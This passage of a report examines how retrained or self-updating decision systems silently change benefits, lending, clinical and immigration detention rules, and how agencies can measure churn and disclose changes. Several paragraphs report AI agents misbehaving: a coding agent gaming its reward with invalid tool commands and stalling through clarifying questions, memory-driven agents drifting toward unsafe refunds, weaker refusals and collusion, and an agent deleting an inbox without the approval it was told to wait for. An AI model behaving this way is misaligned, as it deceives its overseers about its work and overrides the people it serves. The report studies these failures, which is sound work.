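- Smoothness (β) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

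Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so when this factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the previous year's data justify each reversal. Something like this could happen if drivers crowded onto any road that an app predicted would be quiet. An organisation usually can't rule this out in advance, because it doesn't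 know how D depends on θ.

Even if retraining converges, it may settle on a policy nobody wanted. Another example from the same paper, a biased coin, can be recast as lending. Suppose a bank has two equal groups of borrowers. At the standard interest rate, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would miss a payment. The bank charges more to borrowers with high predicted risk and less to those with low predicted risk. After it deploys the first model, 74% of the first group miss a payment. The second model predicts 74%, so the bank raises their interest slightly, and 74.8% miss a payment. With further retraining, the share who miss a payment settles at 75% in the first group and 25% in the second.

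The model now predicts that 75% will miss a payment, and 75% do, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But the bank's own pricing has widened the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 50, although nobody at the bank chose to widen it.

A more accurate model could be even worse for the riskier borrowers. In this example, the model with the lowest error predicts 83% for the first group, which pushes the true figure up to about 77%. Its predictions are too high, but its overall error is still lower because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. "Optimal" in this theory refers only to prediction error, and a lender or regulator would usually care about other things too.

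Perdomo and colleagues also proved, under similar assumptions, that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem with higher sensitivity, where ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error on the data it produces.

Newer work does not need the condition on ε. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo about learning procedures whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After enough rounds of such a procedure, a random mixture of all the versions so far is approximately stable, however the population responds. For a benefits agency, this could mean picking a version at random for each claimant, which would be hard to reconcile with treating like cases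 alike.

These results are mostly theorems. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation on real credit records, but they had to model how applicants would respond to the bank.

### Systems that learn while in use

Some commercial products already update too often for anyone to deliberate over each version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and releases new versions throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. Strictly speaking, this is very frequent retraining rather than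 online learning, because each version is a separate release.

The updates improved the product on several measures. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two behaviours its developers didn't want. They discarded examples in which it issued an invalid tool command, so it learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

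A benefits system could go wrong in a similar way. If its reward fell for every mistaken payment but not for delays, it might learn to ask claimants for more and more documents.

An AI agent's behavior can change even if its parameters are fixed. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps using tools such as a browser or database. Many agents save notes on earlier tasks and load them as text when a new task begins. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls it "memory misevolution" when an agent stores episodes that earned good feedback, reuses them in similar situations and gradually departs from its intended objectives.

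Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory of this kind, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings, although no developer had rewritten its instructions or retrained the model.

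In another of their experiments, a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9%.

The sequence of steps that an agent follows can also change automatically. Shao and colleagues let a program search for a better workflow for coding tasks over 20 rounds, and the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one, although the workflow looked harmless.

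In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied whether success on easy tasks can undo earlier training. Their agents answered maths problems either with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7 points, or by unaided reasoning, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one, where the tool was often necessary. In each round the agents worked through simple problems, kept a record of the results and then attempted the hard ones. One model had received extra training that rewarded correct answers and tool use. It used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at first and 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the same model without the extra training fell from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it ended more accurate than the trained version.

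Agents can also copy each other. In a second test, Han and colleagues had eight agents repeatedly choose whether to collude, and all of them could see the results. When collusion needed four participants to succeed, training reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again in later rounds. When collusion needed six or eight participants, early failures discouraged further attempts.

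Restoring an agent's original instructions may not restore its behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's cautious description of itself with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it accumulate memories under the new version. A second model scored how decisive the answers were, and the score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the old description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. This means that (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 68%, of the shift remained, and an administrator could not have detected it by comparing the restored instructions with the originals.

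These experiments are small, and Tallam's used only five test tasks. The models were well behind the best ones available by late 2026, and the researchers often designed the rewards or past experiences to favour the bad behaviour. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a deployed agent would change this way. Standard tests don't help much either. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many check whether an agent can recall a fixed history rather than whether experience gained in use improves what it does next.

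In at least one well-known incident from real use, an agent's behavior changed because it lost an instruction, rather than through learning. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to save space. In a post quoted by the programmer Willison, Yue wrote that compaction lost her original instruction. The agent deleted her inbox. An agent in a benefits office could lose an instruction to get a caseworker's approval in the same way.

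### Changes to incoming data

A model's inputs often come from systems that other teams control. If one of those teams redefines a field, the model may receive different numbers for the same person.

Suppose a claim form has a field for "usual weekly hours". Claimants find this confusing, so a designer changes it to "hours worked last week". People with regular jobs mostly give the same answer to both. A fruit picker who averages 30 hours used to write 30 every month, but now writes 50 one month and 10 the next. If the model treats large swings in hours as a sign of error, irregular earners will face more reviews as their new answers come in, even though their work, the model and its threshold haven't changed.

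Recalibrating a score can also change a decision rule without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the tax office rates the reliability of employers' records from 0 to 100, and the benefits agency reviews claims that involve employers rated below 40. The tax office then adjusts its scale to match actual error rates more closely, and the proportion of employers below 40 rises from 5% to 9%. The ratings may be more accurate, but the agency's reviews now apply to almost twice as many employers, even though its cut-off is still 40.

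As with retraining, nobody made an accountable choice about reviews. The form designer had authority over the form and the tax office over its ratings, but neither had authority over review policy. The people who did may not have known about the changes.

Rizzi and colleagues list reorganisations, new regulations and new technical infrastructure among the causes of drift in business processes. They add that small changes, such as putting a new person in charge of a task, can matter for predictions even if they are too subtle to detect as a stable shift. Their experiments measure predictive accuracy, so they don't show which people would have received a different decision.

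### A locked model in a changing population

Even if an organisation locked its model and fixed the definitions of its inputs, the people the model applies to would still change. Rizzi and colleagues tested a "do nothing" strategy and, like Ferrario and Hatherley, rejected it.

Hospitals saw a sudden change of this kind in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compares the number of alerts before and during the Covid pandemic. Fierce Healthcare reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first Covid case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43/0.65 ≈ 2.2).

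Alerts may have increased because patients were sicker, the model became less accurate, or hospitals changed their settings, and the count alone can't establish why. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two reasons to look into such increases. The model could be less accurate because current patients differ from those in its training data, and overworked staff may start to ignore alerts.

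Fatigue can change the effective decision rule too. Suppose the number of flags at the benefits agency doubles to 4,000 a month, with no extra caseworkers. Each flag gets half as much attention, and caseworkers may approve more of them without checking. Some claimants will then lose money because of evidence that a caseworker would previously have questioned, even though their model scores haven't changed.

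Fixed capacity can also move the threshold automatically. If the agency can carry out only 2,000 reviews a month, it might set the software to select the 2,000 highest scores. Whether a claimant faces review then depends on who else has applied. In the earlier example of a downturn, 2,075 claims scored above the old threshold. With this setting, 75 of those claimants would avoid a review that they would have faced in the same circumstances a few months before, even though the model was locked and nobody had made an update.

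The effects of a written rule can change too. If nobody raises an income limit in line with inflation, it will exclude more people each year. But anyone can find that limit in the regulation and compare it with current wages, whereas the agency may have no record of the lowest score that led to a review last month.

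## How can a change in the effective rule be measured?

An agency that has kept its old model can measure churn, the share of cases that come out differently under the new version. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define it as

C(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of cases, A(xᵢ) and B(xᵢ) are the two versions' outputs for case i, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. In the benefits example, the sum is 1,200 and n is 10,000, so churn is 12%, although the overall review rate doesn't change.

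The agency can't predict churn from accuracy figures alone. Suppose the old version is right in 90% of cases and the new one in 91%. If the new version is right in every case where the old one was, plus another 1%, churn is 1%. If the two versions make their mistakes on entirely different cases, churn is 10% + 9% = 19%. This is the maximum when there are only two possible outputs, because the versions can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong.

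### Harmful flips and corrections

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) concentrates on harmful flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A flip from wrong to right is a correction. A flip from one wrong answer to another requires at least three possible outputs, so it can't happen in a benefits model that only chooses between review and no review.

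When a system has only two possible outputs, the churn is the sum of corrections and harmful flips, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them. If version 2 is one percentage point more accurate than version 1, it gets 100 more claims right each month, so the 1,200 changes must be 650 corrections and 550 harmful flips. The agency could truthfully report an improvement while mishandling 550 claims a month that the old version would have handled correctly.

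To count harmful flips, the agency needs to know which claims contain errors, and it usually learns this only by reviewing them. While version 1 is in use, the agency reviews the 600 claims that only version 1 flags, but not the 600 that only version 2 would flag. It would have to review a random sample of those as well.

Adam and colleagues focus on harmful flips because these undermine users' trust. A caseworker who has learned which claims the model handles well may rely on it for claims it now gets wrong. But a measure of whether the rule has changed should count corrections too, because a claimant who newly faces a review has been treated differently even if the reviewer finds an error.

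Harmful flips also occur when a company replaces a language model with a newer one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs, available when the models answer, that a particular answer would get worse, but found none that worked universally.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Several models usually fit past data about equally well. Suppose one model relies mainly on irregular income and another on late paperwork, and both find the same number of errors. A seasonal worker who files on time will face a review under the first model but not under the second.

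Statisticians call the group of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. If h₀ is the best model and M(h) is a model's error, the set contains every model h with

M(h) ≤ M(h₀) + ε

where ε is the loss of performance that the organisation would tolerate. Training produces one member of this set, and accidents such as the random numbers used to start the process can determine which one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that churn between the best model and any other member is at most twice the best model's error rate plus ε. With an error rate of 10% and an ε of one percentage point, this allows churn of up to 21%.

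According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that near-optimal models disagree most about cases close to the threshold, and that this disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups. The paper adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the resulting problem. For example, an applicant refused a loan by one model can object that an equally accurate model would have approved it.

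### How much churn does retraining cause?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured churn on three datasets about income and lending. They simulated a large update by training one neural network on half the data and another on all of it. For a small update, the first network got 95% of the data. To test whether an organisation could identify the unstable cases in advance, they also trained several versions of the old model with different random starting points and marked every case on which these versions disagreed.

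| Dataset | Cases | Churn, large update | Share marked in advance | Churn, small update | Share marked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income over $50,000) | 16,256 | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit (default on a loan) | 30,000 | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| HMDA (loan granted) | 244,107 | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

The networks' overall performance stayed almost the same. A different type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, had higher churn after the large update, between 6.7% and 12%.

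Prastalo and Jablonka found higher rates in chemistry models in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (May 2026). They used nine datasets on questions such as whether a molecule can enter the brain. For each dataset, they trained the same kind of network ten times, each time on a random resample of the same training data, and compared every pair. On average, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two runs, but 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules changed class. In the three most unbalanced datasets, molecules from the rarer class changed class two to four times as often as the others. This could matter to a benefits agency, because claims with errors are usually the rarer class too.

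One extra training run helped identify which predictions would flip. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by how much two runs disagreed about them. The top 30% contained 48% to 83% of all flips, depending on the dataset, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size. With ten runs, the top 30% contained 58% to 100%. If the method worked as well on benefit claims, an agency that used one extra run and checked the 3,000 highest-ranked of its 10,000 claims would find roughly 580 to 1,000 of the 1,200 changes.

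The chemistry training sets had only 304 to 4,658 molecules, so an agency with years of claims may see less churn, but more data may not eliminate it. When Prastalo and Jablonka increased one training set from 200 to 968 molecules, churn fell only from 18.2% to 16.1%. They also warn that low churn doesn't show that a model is correct, because a model can make the same mistakes every time.

Near-optimal models don't always disagree this much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built many scoring models with similar accuracy and calculated how often two of them would agree about the same person. Agreement was substantially higher than the worst case that theory allows. This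 may be partly because the models were simple, with whole-number weights and a rule that progress in rehabilitation could not raise a person's score.

An agency therefore has to measure its own churn and compare it with a baseline, which it can get by retraining the old model on resamples of the old data. If two such models disagree about 11% of claims, most of the 12% churn after an update could be chance. If they disagree about 3%, the new data probably made a real difference. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends varying the training settings as well as the data, because both are important sources of conflicting predictions. Even if all the churn is chance, 1,200 people still get a different outcome, and the agency will find it even harder to justify the change to them.

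### Monitoring overall rates

The simplest check is to watch the overall review rate. In the benefits example, it can't detect the change, however much data the agency collects, because the agency set version 2's threshold to keep the rate at 20%.

Overall success rates can be just as uninformative. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate two updates to a model that predicts which patients will need admission to hospital. One update was an ordinary retraining on the same inputs. The other added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had within three hours of arrival. Each version put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list.

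With the laboratory results, the list caught 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8%. In a repeat of the test with 100,000 stays at a second hospital, the share for this group fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. A hospital that tracked only the length of the list and its overall success would have concluded that the update was an improvement.

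### Monitoring groups

The agency can also compare review rates for particular groups. The number of claims it needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect and on two error rates. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of claims needed from each version:

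n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 25% to 40%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.24) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

The agency therefore needs about 150 claims from irregular earners under each version. It receives 2,000 a month, so it would have enough within two or three days of the update. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 25% to 30%, would take about 1,250 claims per version. A local office with 20 irregular earners a month would need more than seven months to collect even 150.

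The main weakness of this test is that somebody has to think of the right group. In Siddappa and colleagues' study, the group that lost out was patients without laboratory results, whom equality monitoring doesn't normally cover as a category. In every racial group, their chance of being on the list fell while the chance for patients with results rose, so a comparison between races could easily have missed the problem.

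Testing many groups helps, but if the agency tests 20 of them at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm per update. Group rates also hide changes that cancel out within a group, as half of the 1,200 changes in the example do. Live monitoring compares different people in different months, so a downturn that changes who has irregular income can look like a change in the rule.

### Running reference cases

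Reference cases avoid this last problem, because the agency runs the same fixed set through every version. If it picks 500 past claims at random and true churn is 12%, it should find about 60 differences. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or about three percentage points, so the agency would estimate churn at between 9% and 15%. A locked model should give no differences at all. The test can therefore distinguish a retrained model from an unchanged one that is meeting more irregular earners.

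Even if the agency finds no differences among 500 cases, true churn could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 claims a month. A random set of 500 will also contain few claims from small groups. If 1% of claims come from families with a disabled child, the set will include only about five of them. The agency can deliberately add more of these claims and give each one less weight when it estimates overall churn.

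Reference cases will miss some changes, however many there are. If a designer rewrites the question about weekly hours, the stored claims still contain answers to the old question. If overworked caseworkers start accepting flags without checking them, the effective rule changes but the model's outputs don't. And if the software always selects the 2,000 highest scores, the agency can't tell whether a stored claim would go to review without also scoring the claims it would be ranked against. Reference cases also become dated as claimants' circumstances change, so the agency should add recent ones and keep the old set for comparison.

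### When the reasons change but the outcomes don't

Caputo's disability model switched from work history to medical evidence while its approval rate barely moved. Churn could also miss the switch. Suppose the people in the reference set who have long work histories are the same people who have complete medical files. Relying on either input then leads to the same approvals, so churn is zero. The switch affects only applicants who have one without the other. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for near-optimal models relying on different inputs, and measures it separately from differences in predictions.

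An analyst can test for a change by deleting the employment record from each reference claim and running the edited claims through both versions of the model. If 30% of approvals became refusals under the old version and 4% under the new one, the model now relies much less on work history. However, edited claims can be unrealistic. Few 60-year-olds have no employment record, so a model's response to such a claim may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones.

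If the model adds up weighted inputs, the analyst can directly compare the weights before and after a change. In Siddappa and colleagues' study, the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41 when the model gained laboratory results. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the results probably captured some of what age had indicated. An older patient without tests lost the benefit of the higher weight and had no laboratory results to make up for it.

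The researchers then retrained the model with parts of the new information missing, to find out why untested patients had dropped off the list. Given only whether each patient had been tested, the model caught 9.6% of the untested patients who were later admitted. With the results but no separate indicator of testing, it caught 11.6%. With random numbers in place of the results, it caught 18.7%, almost the same as after ordinary retraining. They concluded that the model had mainly learned to treat untested patients as lower-risk. But in a version that predicted intensive care or death, the test results accounted for the whole loss, and the indicator made little difference.

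Changes in weights can also be misleading. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, weight can shift from one to the other without changing many decisions. Singh and Castillo found that models can have different weights without disagreeing severely about individuals.

Large neural networks have too many weights to compare this way. Engineers often use feature attributions instead, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, for example by changing the inputs slightly and observing the effect. Hatherley points out that such explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. Some methods have produced plausible explanations even for untrained models. Feature attributions also describe only one version of a model at a time.

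An agency could calculate attributions for both versions and compare them, but attributions are approximations, so some of the difference might come from the method. Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations, which would directly address why one version gave a patient one diagnosis and an earlier version gave a similar patient another, though these would still be approximations. For now, editing cases gives the agency firmer evidence because it can observe what each version does.

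### Update opacity

Measurements like these may satisfy an analyst, but a caseworker may still be unable to explain why a claim that would have passed in May goes to review in June. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. This can happen even when they understand each version reasonably well.

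Ferrario and Hatherley describe several reasons users may not learn how a system has changed. The organisation may not have kept the old version or a log of changes. It may keep the information in technical files that users can't get to in time. Or users may receive it in a form they can't understand. Their example is a hospital system that recommends where to treat stroke patients. After a software upgrade to the scanners, the supplier retrains the model, and overall performance improves slightly. But the system now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often, and doctors who have learned when to trust it don't know this. If a patient comes to harm, the supplier can show that the system met its requirements and the hospital that it trained its staff, but nobody can show that the doctor knew about the change.

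One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can ask an expert for reasons, and that one model can affect millions of decisions at once. The point about scale seems stronger, because people's explanations of their own judgements can also be unreliable.

### Which changes to disclose

Telling users about every change would not solve the problem. Cursor releases new versions of its Tab model throughout the day, and a caseworker whose software changed that often would soon stop reading the notices. Telling users nothing isn't acceptable either, because they would go on relying on habits they formed with an older version.

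Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The organisation first chooses a set of measurements that describe whether the system is working properly, such as accuracy, stability and performance for particular groups. A serious deterioration moves the system to a lower level and calls for escalation, for example by restoring the old version. For smaller changes, the organisation calculates how far the measurements have moved since deployment and informs users if

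Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same list after update i, and Δ measures the distance between them. The threshold ε is unrelated to the one for near-optimal models. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the benefits agency tracks three review rates. The overall rate doesn't change, the rate for irregular earners rises by 15 percentage points, and the rate for everyone else falls by 3.75, so the distance is 18.75 points. With a threshold of 10, the agency would have to tell its caseworkers about the change. If it tracked only the overall rate, the distance would be zero and it would tell them nothing, even though the rates for both groups had changed.

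Comparing each version with the one at deployment detects a large change made in small steps. Suppose the same change arrived in five equal updates, each raising the rate for irregular earners by 3 points and lowering the rate for everyone else by 0.75. Each version would differ from the previous one by 3.75 points, below the threshold of 10. After the third update, the version in use would differ from the one at deployment by 11.25 points, which is above the threshold.

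When a change crosses the threshold, Ferrario and Hatherley recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. A doctor might see a one-line notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, while an auditor gets the full test results. If the supplier decides that an update falls below the threshold, it has to record that decision and remain accountable for it. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each organisation, and nobody has yet tested whether such notices help users rely on a changed system appropriately. Their threshold is also mainly for the people who use a system, so an agency would still have to decide separately when the law requires it to tell claimants.

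## What happened when government software changed policy without public notice?

In several documented cases, government software has applied a different rule from the stated policy, or a new rule that the public had no proper chance to see. In most of these cases, people had edited the rule or coded it wrongly. Learning may have played a part in only one, a Dutch model that selected childcare benefit claims for checking. The fullest evidence comes from a program that recommends whether US immigration officers should detain the people they arrest.

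### Immigration detention in the United States

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it has to decide whether to detain that person until an immigration judge can consider the case. Federal law requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain criminal convictions. It lets ICE detain the others or release them, either on a bond of at least $1,500 or on other conditions. Under the regulations, an officer may release people who show that they are not dangerous and are likely to attend their hearings. ICE agrees that officers must consider each case individually.

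Since 2013, officers have received a recommendation from a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains how it works. The program awards points for facts from databases and an interview, such as past offences or the date of entry. It uses the points to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, each as low, medium or high. It then converts the two ratings into a recommendation, which was originally one of four: release, detain but allow bond, detain without bond, or let a supervisor decide. The officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

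ICE removed bond from the program's four recommendations in February 2015, under President Obama, and release on June 5, 2017, under President Trump. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, reports that the 2017 update also made the program refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The program then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, although the statute and regulations still allowed bond and release.

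The scoring apparently became stricter too. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*, a brief for people in detention, Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020) describe a points table that ICE had to disclose. Before the update, people who had entered the country illegally before 2014 got 0 points for their manner of entry, and people with an unknown entry date got 1. Afterwards both groups seem to have got 14, the same as recent arrivals. A total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating, so the update alone could have moved someone who crossed the border illegally in 1995 into the high-risk group.

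ICE knew about this change, whereas an agency that retrains a model might not notice that its policy has changed. According to Belsher and colleagues, ICE emailed its field offices on June 6, 2017 that all the program's recommendations would "now be compliant" with that year's executive orders on immigration. The public got an explanation only a year later, when journalists asked for one. Defense One (2018) reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it had removed the "release" recommendation to bring ICE's processes into line with an executive order.

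Most of the details became public because outsiders sued for records. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue ICE to get detention data it had requested, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Evans and Koulish were the first to publish the program's scoring rules, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), after records requests and a lawsuit of their own.

### How far did releases fall?

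NYCLU's data cover ICE's New York office. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed them for the people who later sued ICE.

| New York decisions | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Bond set, all cases | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Released, low risk on both scores | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
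| Bond set, low risk on both scores | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |

The table overstates the effect of the 2017 update because its first column includes the years before ICE removed the bond recommendation. Koulish and Evans counted 559 decisions to set bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Among people ICE could legally have released, the share detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 94% in 2016, before President Trump took office, and then to 97% in 2017. ICE adopted new enforcement priorities in late 2014, so some of the earlier rise may also reflect a change in whom it arrested. The 2017 update probably mattered more for people with low scores on both risks. ICE detained 35% of them without bond in 2014, about two-thirds after the 2015 update, and between 80% and 100% from 2017.

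Hausman's later study better isolates the effect of the 2017 update. It compares decisions made just before and after June 5, 2017, assuming that little else changed so abruptly. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of the stricter scores, or check whether the update affected some nationalities more than others.

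Officers could have compensated by overruling the program more often, but they did so only slightly more than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. Even before the update, officers had rejected well over half of the program's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations.

The officers had also helped shape the program. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged it by how often staff overrode its recommendations, which gave the designers a reason to make it recommend whatever staff already preferred. In New York, supervisors overrode about 15% of the recommendations for people who posed a low risk to the public in February 2017, and almost 40% in May. The rate fell quickly in June, when the program stopped recommending release. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counts 19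 versions of the program in those years and argues that the edits to the program and its users' preferences shaped each other.

This is a feedback loop like the ones in predictive policing, except that people made each adjustment. If ICE had instead retrained a model every month on its officers' final decisions, the model could have learned to stop recommending release without anyone ordering it.

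### What the plaintiffs alleged and what the judge found

In February 2020, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued on behalf of people the New York office had detained. They alleged that since mid-2017, around the time ICE changed the program, the office had followed an unannounced policy of denying release to almost everyone.

ICE denied that the policy existed. A senior official stated under oath that officers considered each person's circumstances, and that most refusals reflected whom the office arrested. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests involved someone with a conviction or pending charges. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein pointed out that ICE had not claimed this proportion rose sharply around 2017, so the proportion could not explain a sudden fall in releases. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed.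 ICE had already accepted that such a policy would be unlawful, at least without notice and comment. In the spring of 2020, Hellerstein ordered the office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled before trial.

ICE had also objected that no regulation, letter or memorandum contained the alleged policy. Hellerstein replied that a court can infer a policy from an agency's conduct. He cited a case about asylum seekers, in which ICE had granted parole to more than 90% of applicants, but four of its offices later refused 92% to 100%. This reasoning could help people challenge a learned rule, which wouldn't appear in a memorandum either. But the figures in both cases were extreme. A judge might not infer a policy from a rise in reviews of irregular earners from 25% to 40%, especially if the overall review rate had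 not changed.

The ruling was about how the New York office treated people. Hellerstein noted that ICE seemed to have modified the program, but did not decide whether that change itself needed notice and comment.

In November 2020 an ICE official testified that the New York office still considered the altered program's recommendations, and that the only new practice since the court's order was a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons. Belsher and colleagues asked Hellerstein to make ICE go back to the earlier version for the people the order protected.

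The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) left ICE free to change the program, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. ICE promised to decide each case individually, normally within 48 hours of arrest. For three years, it also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers every worksheet and quarterly data on the program's scores and recommendations. If a change to the program removed one of the listed types of data, ICE had to tell them. The program still could not recommend release on its own, so ICE agreed to remind officers that release and bond were "always available" in these cases.

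In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that the office had released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025. Later that year, Newsday reported, Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement. It had released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025. The office had probably never stopped detaining almost everyone, although the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, summarising a press report of the lawyers' motion, described it as doing so "once again". Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply.

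The data that ICE had to hand over made this breach easy to prove, but neither the data nor the reminder restored releases. Letting the program recommend release again might not have been enough either, because officers had rejected most of those recommendations when they still received them.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants to help people with severe physical disabilities at home, for example with bathing and eating. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help they needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still interviewed each person, but the algorithm used the answers to assign the person to a group, which determined their hours. The department chose to switch, and the algorithm did not learn from use.

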